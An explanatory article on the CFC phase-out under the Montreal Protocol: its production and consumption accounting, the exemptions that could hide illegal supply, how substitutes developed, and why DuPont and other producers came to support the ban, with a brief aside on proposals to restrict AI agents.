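# The CFC Ban: Substitutes, Smuggling, the Covert CFC-11 Emissions, and Lessons for Detecting Covert AI Agents

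## What were CFCs, and what exactly was banned?

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are synthetic compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. For about half a century manufacturers sold them as refrigerants, spray-can propellants, solvents and blowing agents, which form the bubbles in plastic foam. CFCs also destroy ozone in the stratosphere, the layer of air that begins roughly 10 to 15 kilometres up. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to limit CFC production, and they later agreed to end production for nearly all uses that let the gas escape. Most producers complied, but smugglers ran a busy trade in CFCs during the 1990s. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported signs that somebody was secretly making one of them, CFC-11. Later work traced much of this CFC-11 to eastern China.

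### The chemicals and the trade

The Belgian chemist Frédéric Swarts first made CFCs in the 1890s. They became an industrial product only after 1928, when Thomas Midgley, Albert Henne and Robert McNary, working for General Motors and its refrigerator division Frigidaire, identified them as refrigerants. Other refrigerants of the time, such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, could poison a household. CFCs are barely toxic, and they do not burn, explode, corrode metal or smell. They also boil and condense at pressures that suit a refrigerator's pump. According to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018), General Motors' partner DuPont perfected the manufacturing process, and the producers then spent four decades promoting other uses. CFC-12 was used mainly in refrigerators and car air conditioners,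 and CFC-11 mainly in foam. Electronics makers used CFC-113 to clean circuit boards.

By 1972 the world was releasing close to a billion pounds (about 450,000 tonnes) a year of fluorocarbons, the wider family that includes CFCs, according to a DuPont invitation to other producers to study the effects. Hairsprays, deodorants and similar products accounted for about half of all emissions of ozone-depleting substances in the mid-1970s, weighted by how much each substance harms ozone. The United States banned non-essential CFC sprays in 1978, but most of Europe kept using them and other uses of CFCs grew, which soon offset the fall in spray-can sales. Cosmetic and convenience sprays still accounted for more than a third of world CFC use in 1987. A kilogram of CFC cost between $1.30 and $1.75 in 1987, so the quantity released in 1972 would have sold for roughly $600 million to $800 million at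 those prices. The refrigerators, cars and electronics that depended on CFCs were worth far more than the gas.

The stability that made CFCs safe in a kitchen is also what makes them dangerous. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them up and rain does not wash them out, so over some years the winds carry them into the stratosphere. There ultraviolet light knocks a chlorine atom off the molecule. The chlorine atom (Cl) pulls an oxygen atom away from ozone (O₃), leaving ordinary oxygen (O₂) and chlorine monoxide (ClO). When the chlorine monoxide meets a free oxygen atom, the two oxygens pair off and the chlorine is free to begin again:

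Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The cycle leaves chlorine unchanged, so a single atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction binds it. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, causing more skin cancer, cataracts and crop damage.

Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland published this hypothesis in *Nature* in 1974. In May 1985 Joseph Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica had dropped steeply every spring since at least 1981, a loss that soon became known as the ozone hole. Farman confidently blamed CFCs. Andersen and colleagues admire him for sounding the alarm but concede that he went beyond the evidence available at the time. Later research showed that he was right. Clouds of ice and acid that form in the Antarctic winter turn dormant chlorine compounds into active ones, which start destroying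 ozone when sunlight returns in spring.

### How the limits work

Twenty-four countries and the European Commission signed the Protocol on 16 September 1987. Its limits bind governments, and each government decides how to hold its own companies to them. What a government must cap is two yearly quantities, production and consumption, which have a narrower meaning in the treaty than in ordinary speech. Under *Article 1*, in the Ozone Secretariat's current text (the Secretariat is the United Nations office that administers the treaty), the sums are:

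Production = amount made − amount destroyed − amount used as feedstock
Consumption = production + imports − exports

Feedstock is a chemical that a factory uses up in making another chemical. Suppose a country makes 10,000 tonnes of CFC-11, destroys 500 and uses 2,000 as feedstock. Its production counts as 7,500 tonnes. If it also imports 1,000 tonnes and exports 3,000, none of it for feedstock, its consumption is 5,500 tonnes. To add different CFCs together, the Secretariat first multiplies the tonnage of each by its ozone-depleting potential, the damage it does per tonne compared with CFC-11. The cap applies to the total, so a country may make more of one CFC if it makes less of another.

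Consumption in this sense differs from use, because a tonne of CFC-12 counts in the year when somebody makes or imports it, even if it then sits in a warehouse for ten years. Governments therefore had to monitor only factories and ports, since they could not have metered every refrigerator and spray can. It also means that compliance is judged on a sum of declared quantities, which includes no measurements of gas.

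*Article 2*, in the Ozone Secretariat's text of 1987, required only a freeze at 1986 levels and then two cuts that would have left developed countries at half that level at the end of the century. But it also allowed the parties (the member governments) to tighten the schedule as the science developed. If they tried and failed to reach consensus, a two-thirds majority that also represented at least half of the parties' total consumption could impose deeper cuts on everyone. Such cuts needed no new ratification and took effect six months after the treaty's depositary formally notified governments of them, unless the parties decided otherwise. The parties tightened the schedule within a few years, and *Article 2A*, in the Ozone Secretariat's current text, now sets the limit at zero. Developing-country parties, to which Article 5 of the Protocol gives later deadlines and financial help, followed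 the slower timetable in the last column, which comes from the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex A* summary.

| | Developed countries, 1987 text | Developed countries, as tightened | Developing-country parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1986 | 1986 | Average of 1995–97 |
| Freeze | July 1989 | July 1989 | July 1999 |
| Cuts from baseline | 20% from July 1993, 50% from July 1998 | 75% from January 1994 | 50% from January 2005, 85% from January 2007 |
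| Full phase-out | None | January 1996 | January 2010 |

After the 1996 phase-out date, producers in developed countries could still make CFCs for the "basic domestic needs" of developing countries, at first up to their average for 1995 to 1997. That allowance fell to 80 per cent of the average in 2003, 50 per cent in 2005, 15 per cent in 2007 and zero in 2010. From 1996 to 2010, newly made CFC-12 could therefore be legal in one country and illegal in another.

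Compliance rests on self-reporting. *Article 7* of the treaty requires every party to report, within nine months of the end of each year, how much it made, destroyed, used as feedstock, imported and exported. By late August 2026, 197 of the 198 parties had reported for 2024, though only 170 had met the deadline, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026). Across all the chemicals the treaty now covers, exporting countries named the destination of 99 per cent of the tonnage they shipped in 2024, but importing countries named the source of only 72 per cent of the tonnage they received. Naming the source is voluntary, but officials need it to match one country's exports against another's imports.

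Independent experts do not routinely check the reports, although they do under the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement on climate. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group that investigates the illegal trade, makes this complaint in its *Briefing to the Informal Meeting on Facilitating Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (2025). It also makes a more basic complaint, that the treaty's compliance committee looks at excess production only when a government has reported it. Some developing countries do face checks as a condition of the money they receive. But a government that does not know about a factory will file a wrong return in good faith. For this reason, the American environmental group NRDC treats measurement of the atmosphere as the treaty's main backstop in *With CFC-11 Success Comes a Time to Reflect (Pt.II)*.

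### What stayed legal

The CFC ban was partial. Governments stopped the production of new CFCs for most uses that release them. They still allowed CFCs for feedstock and essential uses, permitted trade in recycled CFCs, and let people keep equipment that already contained them. Each of these exceptions can hide illegal supply, because legal and illegal CFCs are chemically identical.

Feedstock is by far the largest exemption. The 1987 definition of production, in the Ozone Secretariat's original *Article 1*, let producers subtract only what they destroyed. The parties later let them subtract feedstock too, since a chemical that a reaction uses up should never reach the air. *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, by Reimann, Western and colleagues, traces the continuing exemption to two assumptions made in the 1990s, that plants would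 lose only 0.5 per cent of the material and that feedstock use would shrink. Plants lose more than that, and the use of ozone-depleting substances as feedstock grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024. Six parties reported making 179,037 tonnes of CFCs in 2024, all but 49 tonnes of it for feedstock in their own factories. The 2023 total was higher, at 222,190 tonnes, which the Environmental Investigation Agency calculates was 50 per cent more than the world made in 1998, before any limit applied to developing countries.

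So a large, legal CFC industry still exists. CFC-113 and a close variant, which are used to make polymers and other fluorine chemicals, are now prominent in it. A dishonest producer could still sell part of its output as a solvent or refrigerant and record all of it as feedstock. To detect this, an inspector would have to calculate how much end product the recorded feedstock should have yielded, but governments do not have to report the end products.

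The exemption for essential uses is far smaller. According to the Ozone Secretariat's record of *Decision IV/25*, the parties agreed in 1992 that a use qualifies only if health, safety or the functioning of society depends on it and no acceptable alternative is technically and economically feasible. Even then, producers may make new CFCs for it only if existing stocks and recycled material can't meet the need. Asthma inhalers became the best-known case. Each exemption covers a fixed quantity for a specific purpose, which limits the scope for abuse, but a producer allowed to make CFCs for inhalers still has a working plant and a reason to run it.

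Recycled gas is harder to police. At their first meeting, the parties agreed to count used CFCs like new ones when they crossed a border. They reversed this in 1992 with *Decision IV/24*, which excluded used and recycled material from the calculation of consumption. The aim was sensible, since reusing CFCs from old equipment reduces the need to make new ones. But the decision also covers "reclamation", in which a plant filters, distils and treats used gas until it meets a set standard of performance. Good reclaimed CFC-12 is therefore very hard to tell from new CFC-12 by testing it, so an importer can pass off banned new gas as exempt by writing "recycled" on the form. Article 7 requires separate trade figures for recycled halons (fire-fighting gases that also destroy ozone) and recycled HCFCs (the transitional substitutes for CFCs), but not for recycled CFCs.

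The "bank" is all the CFC that has been made but has not yet escaped into the air, whether it sits in foam, equipment or storage. The treaty's definition of a controlled substance excludes CFCs inside manufactured products, so it covers a tank of CFC-12 but not the CFC-12 in a refrigerator. After 1996, owners could keep their refrigerators and car air conditioners and have them refilled from old stock or recycled gas. This demand for refills gave smugglers a market. The bank also leaks slowly for decades, so CFCs continue to enter the air even if every government reports honestly. To detect illegal production from air measurements, investigators must first estimate how much of the gas comes from the bank.

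### Agents and services

Some people now propose a similar ban for artificial intelligence. It would prohibit or restrict AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction, but leave AI services legal. An AI service does a bounded task on request, such as translating a contract, and then stops. Companies already make money from agents, so governments would again be forbidding a profitable product while a similar one stayed legal.

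## Where did affordable substitutes come from?

People who bought CFCs wanted cold food, insulating foam or clean circuit boards, and few cared which chemical was used. Suppliers could therefore offer a similar but less harmful molecule, or find a method that needed no such molecule. In the United Nations Environment Programme's *Draft Synthesis Report* (1989), expert panels estimated that by 2000 HCFCs would take up to 30 per cent of the existing CFC market, HFCs (hydrofluorocarbons, which contain no chlorine) another 10 per cent, and other products and processes the remaining 60.

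The panels were too cautious about the other products and processes. In *HFC Phasedown Under the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol*, Andersen, Hu and colleagues (2025) estimated that about 85 per cent of replacements contained no fluorocarbon. Their figure covers all ozone-depleting substances, including halons and some other solvents, so it isn't exactly comparable with the 1989 forecast, but the difference is large.

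### The replacements, use by use

CFCs were easiest to replace in spray cans. A propellant only has to push the product out, and hydrocarbons such as propane and butane do that well. They are flammable, so companies that filled cans had to make their production lines safe. The National Academies' *Policy Implications of Greenhouse Warming* (1992) estimated that this would cost $100,000 a line. But it put the price of hydrocarbon propellant at $0.65 a kilogram, against $2.25 for CFCs. Even with 10 cents a kilogram added for safer handling, a company would recover the $100,000 after using about 70 tonnes of propellant on that line. Pump sprays, sticks and roll-ons needed no propellant. Asthma inhalers were the main exception, because drug companies had to develop and test a new propellant that patients could safely breathe.

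Electronics makers had used CFC-113 to wash off flux, the chemical that helps solder stick to a circuit board. No single substitute suited every factory. Some switched to water, and others to alcohol or to terpenes, which are solvents extracted from plants. Others adopted "no-clean" soldering, which leaves so little flux residue that the board doesn't need washing, and so eliminated a chemical, a machine and a production step. Electronics companies also formed the Industry Cooperative for Ozone Layer Protection, whose members published their methods, let other firms use their patented techniques for free and sometimes paid for their suppliers to convert. They could be generous because cleaning was a tiny part of the price of a finished product and none of them made its living from selling solvents.

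Foam accounted for about a quarter of CFC use in the late 1980s. In rigid insulating foam, CFC-11 stays inside the bubbles and slows the passage of heat. HCFC-141b could replace it with few changes to a foam factory's equipment because the two have similar vapour pressures, as *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) explains. Foam makers later moved on to HFCs, hydrocarbons, methyl formate and water, which reacts with one of the foam's ingredients to release carbon dioxide. Hydrocarbons are cheap, but factories that use them need ventilation and fire protection, which are hardest for small workshops to afford.

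Car makers replaced CFC-12 with HFC-134a. The two have similar vapour pressures, but the mineral oil that lubricated older compressors does not mix with HFC-134a, so engineers had to find new oils and adapt other parts. Before 1987 inventors applied for about one American patent a year that mentioned HFC-134a, but between 1987 and 1990 they applied for about 30 a year. Lubricants became prominent in patents on CFC substitutes only after 1987.

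Appliance makers at first planned to use HFC-134a in domestic refrigerators too. In 1992 the campaign group Greenpeace commissioned a prototype cooled by propane and butane from an East German manufacturer, DKK Scharfenstein. The company, soon renamed Foron, began selling this "Greenfreeze" design in 1993, and larger German firms followed with refrigerators that ran on isobutane, another hydrocarbon. Existing refrigerators could not simply switch to hydrocarbons, because a flammable refrigerant requires a different design. But a household refrigerator holds so little refrigerant that a leak is unlikely to reach a concentration that can burn. American regulators still did not approve hydrocarbons for household refrigerators until 2011.

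The table compares the National Academies' 1992 cost assumptions with what Andersen and colleagues report about costs to consumers. They give no cost comparison for foam or car air conditioning.

| Use | Main replacements | Change required | Assumption in 1992 | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerosols | Hydrocarbons, pumps, sticks | Safer filling lines, or no propellant | Propellant $1.60/kg cheaper | Far less expensive |
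| Electronics | No-clean soldering, water, other solvents | New process | Cleaning agents $0.20/kg cheaper, but new equipment | Lower cost, more reliable products |
| Foam | HCFC-141b, then HFCs, hydrocarbons, water | Little for HCFC-141b, fire protection for hydrocarbons | HCFCs at twice the CFC price | – |
| Car air conditioning | HFC-134a | New oil and adapted parts | $50 more per car, HFC at three times the CFC price | – |
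| Domestic refrigerators | Isobutane, HFC-134a | New design for isobutane | $60 more per refrigerator | Lower purchase price and electricity bills |

The most instructive error in the National Academies' worldwide cost estimate concerns refrigerators. The Academies assumed that all 500 million of the world's domestic refrigerators would change to fluorocarbon substitutes at $60 each, for a total of $30 billion, by far the largest equipment cost in the estimate. A year later Foron was selling a refrigerator that needed no fluorocarbon.

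The favourable outcomes in the last column call for some caution. Stephen Andersen co-chaired the 1989 technology panel, and he and his colleagues now campaign for a faster phase-down of HFCs, so they are not neutral judges of how cheap the last transition was. For aerosols, though, the price of the propellant alone supports the favourable outcome.

### Forecasts and actual costs

American producers and users had long predicted a much costlier transition. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed in 1980 to freeze the remaining uses of CFCs, industry blocked the plan. Around that time, manufacturers estimated that substitutes would cost two to five times as much as CFCs. In a 1983 forecast cited by Dugoua, Shapiro and Warhit expected that merely holding production at its 1980 level would raise CFC prices by 500 to 1,000 per cent.

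Economists at the research institute RAND arrived at much smaller sums, partly because they measured the cost to the whole economy rather than to CFC users alone. Palmer and Quinn (1981), in *Economic Impact Assessment of a Chlorofluorocarbon Production Cap*, estimated that a cap on American production would cost the economy between $275 million and $342 million in total, and could shift up to 12 times as much from CFC users and their customers to other parts of the economy. When a cap makes CFCs scarce, a refrigerator company pays more for every kilogram it still buys, but much of that extra money goes to other parts of the economy and is no loss to the country as a whole. A trade association could therefore truthfully warn its members of costs in the billions while an economist put the national cost in the hundreds of millions.

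*Are The Costs of Proposed Environmental Regulations Overestimated?* (Hammitt, 2000) used market prices to check forecasts of what it would cost the United States to cut CFC consumption. The government limited consumption with permits, and as it issued fewer of them, the price of CFCs rose. If the price is $7 a kilogram, users who can switch for less than $7 will do so, and those who would have to spend more will keep buying. The price therefore shows the cost of the last kilogram saved, or the marginal cost. Hammitt followed prices as consumption fell to trace how this cost rose with each further cut, then compared the result with two forecasts.

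RAND published the earlier forecast in May 1986, sixteen months before governments signed the Protocol. It was much too high for CFC-11 and CFC-12. According to *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999), which summarises an earlier version of Hammitt's work, consumption of each gas at $6 to $8 a kilogram was about 40 to 60 per cent below the level RAND had projected without controls. RAND had expected cuts of that size to require higher prices. Harrington and colleagues describe the forecast for CFC-113 as accurate, while Hammitt's published abstract calls it a modest underestimate.

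Prices of $6 to $8 were roughly four to five times what CFCs had cost in 1987, less than the six to eleven times that Shapiro and Warhit had expected from a freeze alone. A good part of the increase was tax. Congress charged $1.37 a pound, or about $3 a kilogram, in 1990 and 1991, which was about twice the price of the product, according to the Institute for Local Self-Reliance's *CFC Phaseout*. The tax gave users a reason to switch, but most of it was a transfer to the Treasury rather than a cost to the country.

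EPA made the opposite mistake in August 1988, eleven months after the signing, by forecasting prices that were too low. Only the more pessimistic of its two scenarios came reasonably close to the prices at which users cut consumption by 40 to 60 per cent in 1990 and 1991.

RAND's analysts overestimated costs, as one would expect of a forecast made before anyone had a strong reason to switch. *Social Cost of Technical Control Options to Reduce Emissions* (Camm, Quinn and colleagues, 1986), which appears to be the forecast in question and which Hammitt helped to write, priced specific technical options using information from industry, so it couldn't include methods that nobody had yet worked out. UNEP's panels warned in 1989 that an analysis based on current technology might overestimate costs because new options were appearing so quickly. EPA, by contrast, underestimated costs, which Hammitt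 attributes partly to the timetable it assumed. Governments later tightened the Protocol beyond that timetable, and users had to make large cuts before the cheapest new methods were ready.

Forecasts of regulatory costs ran high for CFCs, but they do not always do so. Harrington and colleagues compared forecasts and outcomes for 25 rules, most of them American, and found that officials had overestimated the total cost of 12 and underestimated it for six. Often the estimate was too high only because the rule had reduced pollution by less than planned. *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (2011) cautions that an average error on the high side does not necessarily prove bias.

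Critics of the ban still expected much larger costs as it took effect. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank opposed to most regulation, published *The High Cost Of Cool* shortly before the 1996 deadline. It forecast that the phase-out would cost American users of refrigeration and air conditioning between $44.5 billion and $99.4 billion over a decade, or about $4 billion to $10 billion a year. The National Academies had forecast $2 billion a year for all American uses, though they left out taxes and the cost of scrapping equipment early. Neither figure is a measurement of actual costs. More than ten years later, Lieberman's *Doomsday Déjà vu* still called the costs substantial, whereas Andersen and colleagues maintain that most people never noticed an increase in the cost of owning the products. Both can be right, because $2 billion a year was a great deal of money but came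 to about $8 for each American.

### Did the substitutes exist before the treaty?

A popular explanation of the Protocol's success is that industry already had the substitutes, so governments were asking little of it. *The New York Times* gave this explanation in 2002, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 2007 that American manufacturers had already begun to switch. Scott Barrett's economic theory of environmental treaties fits this explanation. In his model, countries join a large agreement only when cutting pollution is cheap, and then they would have made most of the cuts anyway.

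Much of this explanation is true. Chemists had known about HCFCs and HFCs since the 1930s, and factories already made one of them, HCFC-22, on a large scale. Americans had been buying CFC-free sprays since the 1970s. *Technical Options for Reducing Chlorofluorocarbon Emissions* (Mooz, Dole et al., 1982), a RAND report, examined about 100 ways to reduce emissions and identified nine that could together cut them by about a third without serious economic harm to the country. By 1989, UNEP's panels thought the world could halve its CFC use at little or no net cost.

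But the 1987 text only required countries to cut CFCs by half. To replace the rest, companies needed chemicals that they had never sold as refrigerants, blowing agents or solvents. Chemists knew the structure of HFC-134a, but nobody knew how to make it cheaply in bulk, whether years of exposure would harm workers, or which oil to use with it in a compressor. Some manufacturers had started research on such questions in the late 1970s but stopped around 1981, because substitutes would probably cost several times as much as CFCs and, with no regulation in sight, they had no customers for them.

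Dugoua tested whether the treaty changed this. She listed 14 HCFCs and HFCs that experts considered the best candidates to replace CFCs, and searched for their names in 2.6 million American patents and 1.8 million scientific articles. Patents and articles that mentioned them were few before 1987 and showed little upward trend, but then multiplied. Since research of all kinds might have been growing, she needed a comparison group. For this she chose industrial chemicals that American law lists as hazardous air pollutants, such as benzene and formaldehyde. They have similar industrial uses but no connection with ozone. From these she selected the 28 whose trend before 1987 was closest to that of the substitutes, and calculated:

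Effect = (change in yearly count for substitutes) − (change in yearly count for comparison chemicals)

She found 21 extra patents a year for each substitute between 1988 and 1992, an increase of almost 400 per cent over the pre-treaty average of 5.4. For scientific articles, measured up to 1995, she found about 13 extra a year, an increase of more than 500 per cent from a base of 2.2.

These percentages are probably too high, because about 40 per cent of the patents mention more than one substitute and the method counts those patents once for each substitute. Dugoua therefore also treated the 14 substitutes as a single unit and compared it with a "synthetic control", a weighted blend of other chemicals whose patent and article counts had closely followed those of the substitutes up to 1985. By this more cautious estimate, patents still rose by about 135 per cent and articles by about 177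 per cent.

She then considered whether companies had made their discoveries earlier and kept them secret. If so, they should have rushed to patent them as soon as the treaty created a market, before a rival could. But monthly patent counts rose gradually for years after September 1987, with no such rush. DuPont and its competitor Allied did apply for some influential patents within weeks of the signing, so they probably had a head start, but they applied for most of theirs after 1989. Of the 566 firms that obtained patents on the substitutes after 1987, 87 per cent had never done so before. Consumer pressure doesn't explain much either, since patents also rose sharply for nearly all the substitutes used only in industrial applications that the public never sees.

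The study can't separate the effect of the treaty from the effects of everything that came with it. Its estimate includes the tighter limits of 1990 and 1992 and the American law that put them into practice. Scientists also established in March 1988 that CFCs were causing the ozone hole, which might have led chemical companies to expect a ban even without the Protocol. The 14 molecules in the study are all fluorocarbons, but most of the eventual replacements were hydrocarbons, water, pumps and new ways of working. These other substitutes often already existed, especially for aerosols.

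The evidence suggests that existing substitutes made the first agreement possible and that the agreement then helped to produce the rest. Dugoua describes a ratchet in which a modest but binding cut gives companies a reason to do research, the research lowers the expected cost of the next cut, and governments can then agree to it. Investment followed the same pattern. By the middle of 1989, several large chemical companies had started to build plants for HCFCs and HFCs, although the final results of toxicity tests were still at least two years away. Companies don't usually take that risk unless they are confident that the old product will be phased out.

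### Substitutes that needed substitutes

The chemists who looked for close relatives of CFCs started from the same molecule and replaced its chlorine with hydrogen:

CFC-12 (CCl₂F₂) → HCFC-22 (CHClF₂) → HFC-32 (CH₂F₂)

Because HCFCs contain hydrogen, natural reactions in the lower atmosphere break most of them down before they can reach the stratosphere. But they also contain chlorine, and some of it still gets there. HFCs contain no chlorine and leave the ozone layer almost untouched, but many of them trap far more heat than the same weight of carbon dioxide. The parties placed limits on HCFCs in 1992 and brought forward their phase-out in 2007. In 2016 they adopted the Kigali Amendment, which requires countries to phase down HFCs to protect the climate.

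Car manufacturers replaced CFC-12 in air conditioners with HFC-134a, and have since been replacing HFC-134a with HFO-1234yf, a fluorocarbon that breaks down within days and so does little to warm the climate. HFO-1234yf is expensive, as new refrigerants tend to be while they are under patent, made in small plants and sold by few producers. Sherry, Nolan and colleagues (2017) considered what it might cost once those conditions had changed. It may be replaced in turn, because it breaks down into trifluoroacetic acid, a very persistent substance that some definitions class among the "forever chemicals". The industry also spent $2 billion trying to make carbon dioxide work as a refrigerant in cars, an effort that Andersen and colleagues call a distraction.

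Later substitutes sometimes cost less than earlier ones. Many makers of room air conditioners moved from HCFC-22 to R-410A, a half-and-half blend of HFC-32 and HFC-125, and then found that HFC-32 on its own cost less and used less electricity in hot weather. Chinese manufacturers adopted it well before the Kigali Amendment required them to. Andersen and colleagues think that governments and companies should have gone straight to hydrocarbons and other non-fluorocarbon options in several uses, including domestic refrigerators. But they defend the use of an interim refrigerant in car air conditioning, because waiting for a perfect one would have prolonged CFC-12 emissions.

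Each new limit, however, can make a legal substitute scarce while factories still depend on it. Whether a factory then has reason to return to CFCs depends on the kind of substitute it chose. An electronics company that has stopped washing its circuit boards has no use for CFC-113, and an aerosol filler would have to pay more to go back to CFCs. But a foam maker that adopted HCFC-141b because it worked in its old machines can still use CFC-11 in them. If HCFC-141b becomes expensive, as it did in China after 2013, only the law and the difficulty of finding a supplier discourage the foam maker from switching back.

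## Why did CFC producers come to support a ban?

Refrigerator and foam companies could buy another chemical, but CFC producers stood to lose a business, and they fought restrictions for more than a decade. In September 1986 DuPont, the largest producer, publicly supported an international limit, and in March 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs. Historians disagree about whether DuPont was following the science, trying to avoid something worse or looking for profit.

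### DuPont's two reversals

In the mid-1970s DuPont owned more than half of American CFC capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997, *There's Money in the Air*). Yet CFCs brought in only 2 per cent of its revenue in 1987 (Falkner, 2005, *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*), so a ban threatened one division but not the company as a whole. CFCs probably made up an even smaller share of DuPont's profit, because their margins were below average.

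In 1972, DuPont invited other producers to help fund research on the environmental effects of CFCs. Nineteen companies formed a panel that eventually gave at least $20 million to university and government scientists, Andersen and colleagues report. In June 1975, a year after Molina and Rowland published their hypothesis, DuPont promised in a newspaper advertisement to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs endangered health by depleting ozone. *Du Pont*, a campaign document that attacks the company, contrasts this pledge with a trade-magazine report from the next month, in which DuPont's chairman called the hypothesis "a science fiction tale". The company also urged Congress to wait two or three years for better science and warned that industries connected with CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans.

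American consumers began turning away from CFC sprays before the government banned them. Johnson Wax dropped CFCs from its sprays in 1975, other brands followed, and the federal ban of 1978 ended most of the remaining use in aerosols. This left American producers with too many factories, and for over a decade they could not raise CFC prices faster than inflation. European producers, meanwhile, kept supplying their own aerosol industry. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that American manufacturers lost about 20 per cent of the world market. DuPont therefore knew from experience that a rule applying only in the United States could reduce its share of the world market.

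DuPont spent about $70 million on substitutes in the second half of the 1970s but had abandoned the work by about 1981. In 1980 it helped found the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of producers and users, to resist EPA's plan to extend controls beyond aerosols. The Reagan administration soon lost interest in the plan, and the National Academy of Sciences lowered its forecast of eventual ozone loss to between 2 and 4 per cent.

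In June 1986, a year after the discovery of the ozone hole, two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, reviewed the evidence again. CFC production was growing, and in almost every scenario they tested, further growth led to significant ozone loss. Senior managers accepted their conclusion that production should stay at its existing level. In a statement sent out on 26 September, DuPont said it still saw no immediate danger but thought it prudent to limit emissions worldwide, because nobody could specify a safe rate of growth. It added that substitutes could be available in volume in roughly five years if there were incentives to produce them, which neither the market nor regulators had yet provided.

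DuPont supported a cap but resisted anything stronger. It wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years, while the EPA wanted ten. It backed the Protocol, with its 50 per cent cut, but still argued publicly that the science did not justify an immediate reduction. In February 1988 three senators asked the company to stop making CFCs. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, refused on 4 March, writing that the evidence did not point to a need for dramatic cuts.

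On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists convened by NASA, reported that ozone over the Northern Hemisphere had fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent, and by up to 6 per cent in winter. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs, and it soon set 2000 as its target. In 1991 its executives urged EPA to speed up the official timetable, and that October the company brought its own deadline forward to 1996, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991). DuPont later planned to stop in 1994, but the American government asked it to keep producing CFCs for another year because car makers feared they would run short of CFC-12 for servicing older air conditioners.

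### The other producers

Britain's ICI was slower to support a ban, and Andersen and colleagues call it obstructionist even after the Protocol was signed. European producers still sold much of their output for sprays, so they would have a lot of spare capacity for exports once aerosol makers switched away from CFCs. They wanted the treaty to protect those exports, and American producers did not. The Europeans also suspected that DuPont had changed its position because it had secretly found a good substitute. Early in 1987 the European producers' trade body accepted a limit on world production, but only one that left room for growth. Atochem of France opposed the treaty until the negotiations ended.

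Once governments had signed, the large European companies adapted quickly. A week after DuPont's announcement, a British minister told Parliament that ICI planned to increase its investment in alternatives rapidly (Hansard, 1988). Germany's Hoechst endorsed an eventual phase-out in December 1988, after a parliamentary commission had called for a 95 per cent cut. Four months later it set a target of 1995, five years ahead of DuPont's. CFCs made up only about 0.5 per cent of Hoechst's turnover, and its managers were already moving from cheap bulk chemicals to more profitable specialised ones.

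Smaller American firms had less to gain. By August 1988 Pennwalt and the much larger Allied-Signal had announced that they would leave the CFC business, though neither gave a date. Pennwalt tried to compete in the new refrigerants and foam chemicals, but it and the two other smallest American producers had all been sold by 1989, according to *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out* (Gareau, 2010). Producers in developing countries were also likely to lose, since they had neither the technology for the substitutes nor the money to develop it.

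### Science, regulation or profit?

DuPont attributed its 1988 decision to science. One of its managers, Dwight Bedsole, told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial consequences during the week of the decision. The dates give this account some support. The company reversed its position within three weeks of Heckert's refusal, and the main event in between was the panel's report. DuPont's McFarland had been the panel's only industry member, so the company had an expert who could judge the findings at first hand.

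But other companies read the same report, and most industries that used CFCs went on defending the 50 per cent cut. Falkner argues that DuPont could have done the same. Heckert had also written his refusal months after an expedition to Antarctica found strong evidence that chlorine was destroying the ozone there. And in 1986, by DuPont's own account, the scientific uncertainties were still large. New science therefore explains the date of the second reversal better than it explains why DuPont acted before the others.

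The evidence from 1986 suggests that producers feared American regulation. Maxwell and Briscoe, whom DuPont officials helped with their research, report that Steed and the Alliance's director thought strict domestic rules were inevitable unless industry acted. EPA officials were saying publicly that only an immediate 85 per cent cut in production would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. That September, DuPont called for international action and mentioned "significant trade and economic equity questions". Its support for the Protocol depended on assurances that European producers would gain no advantage. DuPont had already lost business to Europe once, and all of this is consistent with wanting to avoid losing more. Fear of lawsuits from people with skin cancer is another plausible motive, but neither Maxwell and Briscoe nor Falkner offers evidence of it.

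The argument from profit is that CFCs had become a poor business and substitutes promised to be a better one. CFCs were a cheap commodity, and DuPont had to give big customers large discounts. Maxwell and Briscoe report that producers expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. Few companies could make them, so competition would be weaker and margins wider. Customers would accept the higher price because the chemical was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. But they would not buy substitutes while cheaper CFCs were on sale, so only governments could create this market.

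*Lost in Ozone Again* (2011) uses DuPont's patents to make the same case. DuPont identified HFC-134a as a possible replacement in 1976, patented a way to make it in 1980, and applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives around the time of the Protocol. In 1988 the head of its Freon division spoke of "an opportunity for a billion-pound market".

However, that remark and most of the technical progress came after the treaty. In Grist's *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (2011), Ted Parson, who wrote a history of ozone policy, says he found no major breakthrough in any important use before March 1988 and points out that DuPont protested against deep cuts throughout the negotiations. A company with a finished substitute would have had little reason to protest. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*, even after the decision to stop production,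 DuPont expected safety tests on HFC-134a to take at least five years, and a promising replacement for CFC-based solvents had just proved highly toxic to laboratory animals.

Parson traces the story of a secret breakthrough to a 1993 article by writers who had interviewed ICI executives and believed them. James Maxwell appears to have co-written that article. In a more careful 1997 article, Maxwell and Briscoe describe DuPont's progress on substitutes as limited and mention a breakthrough only as something the Europeans feared.

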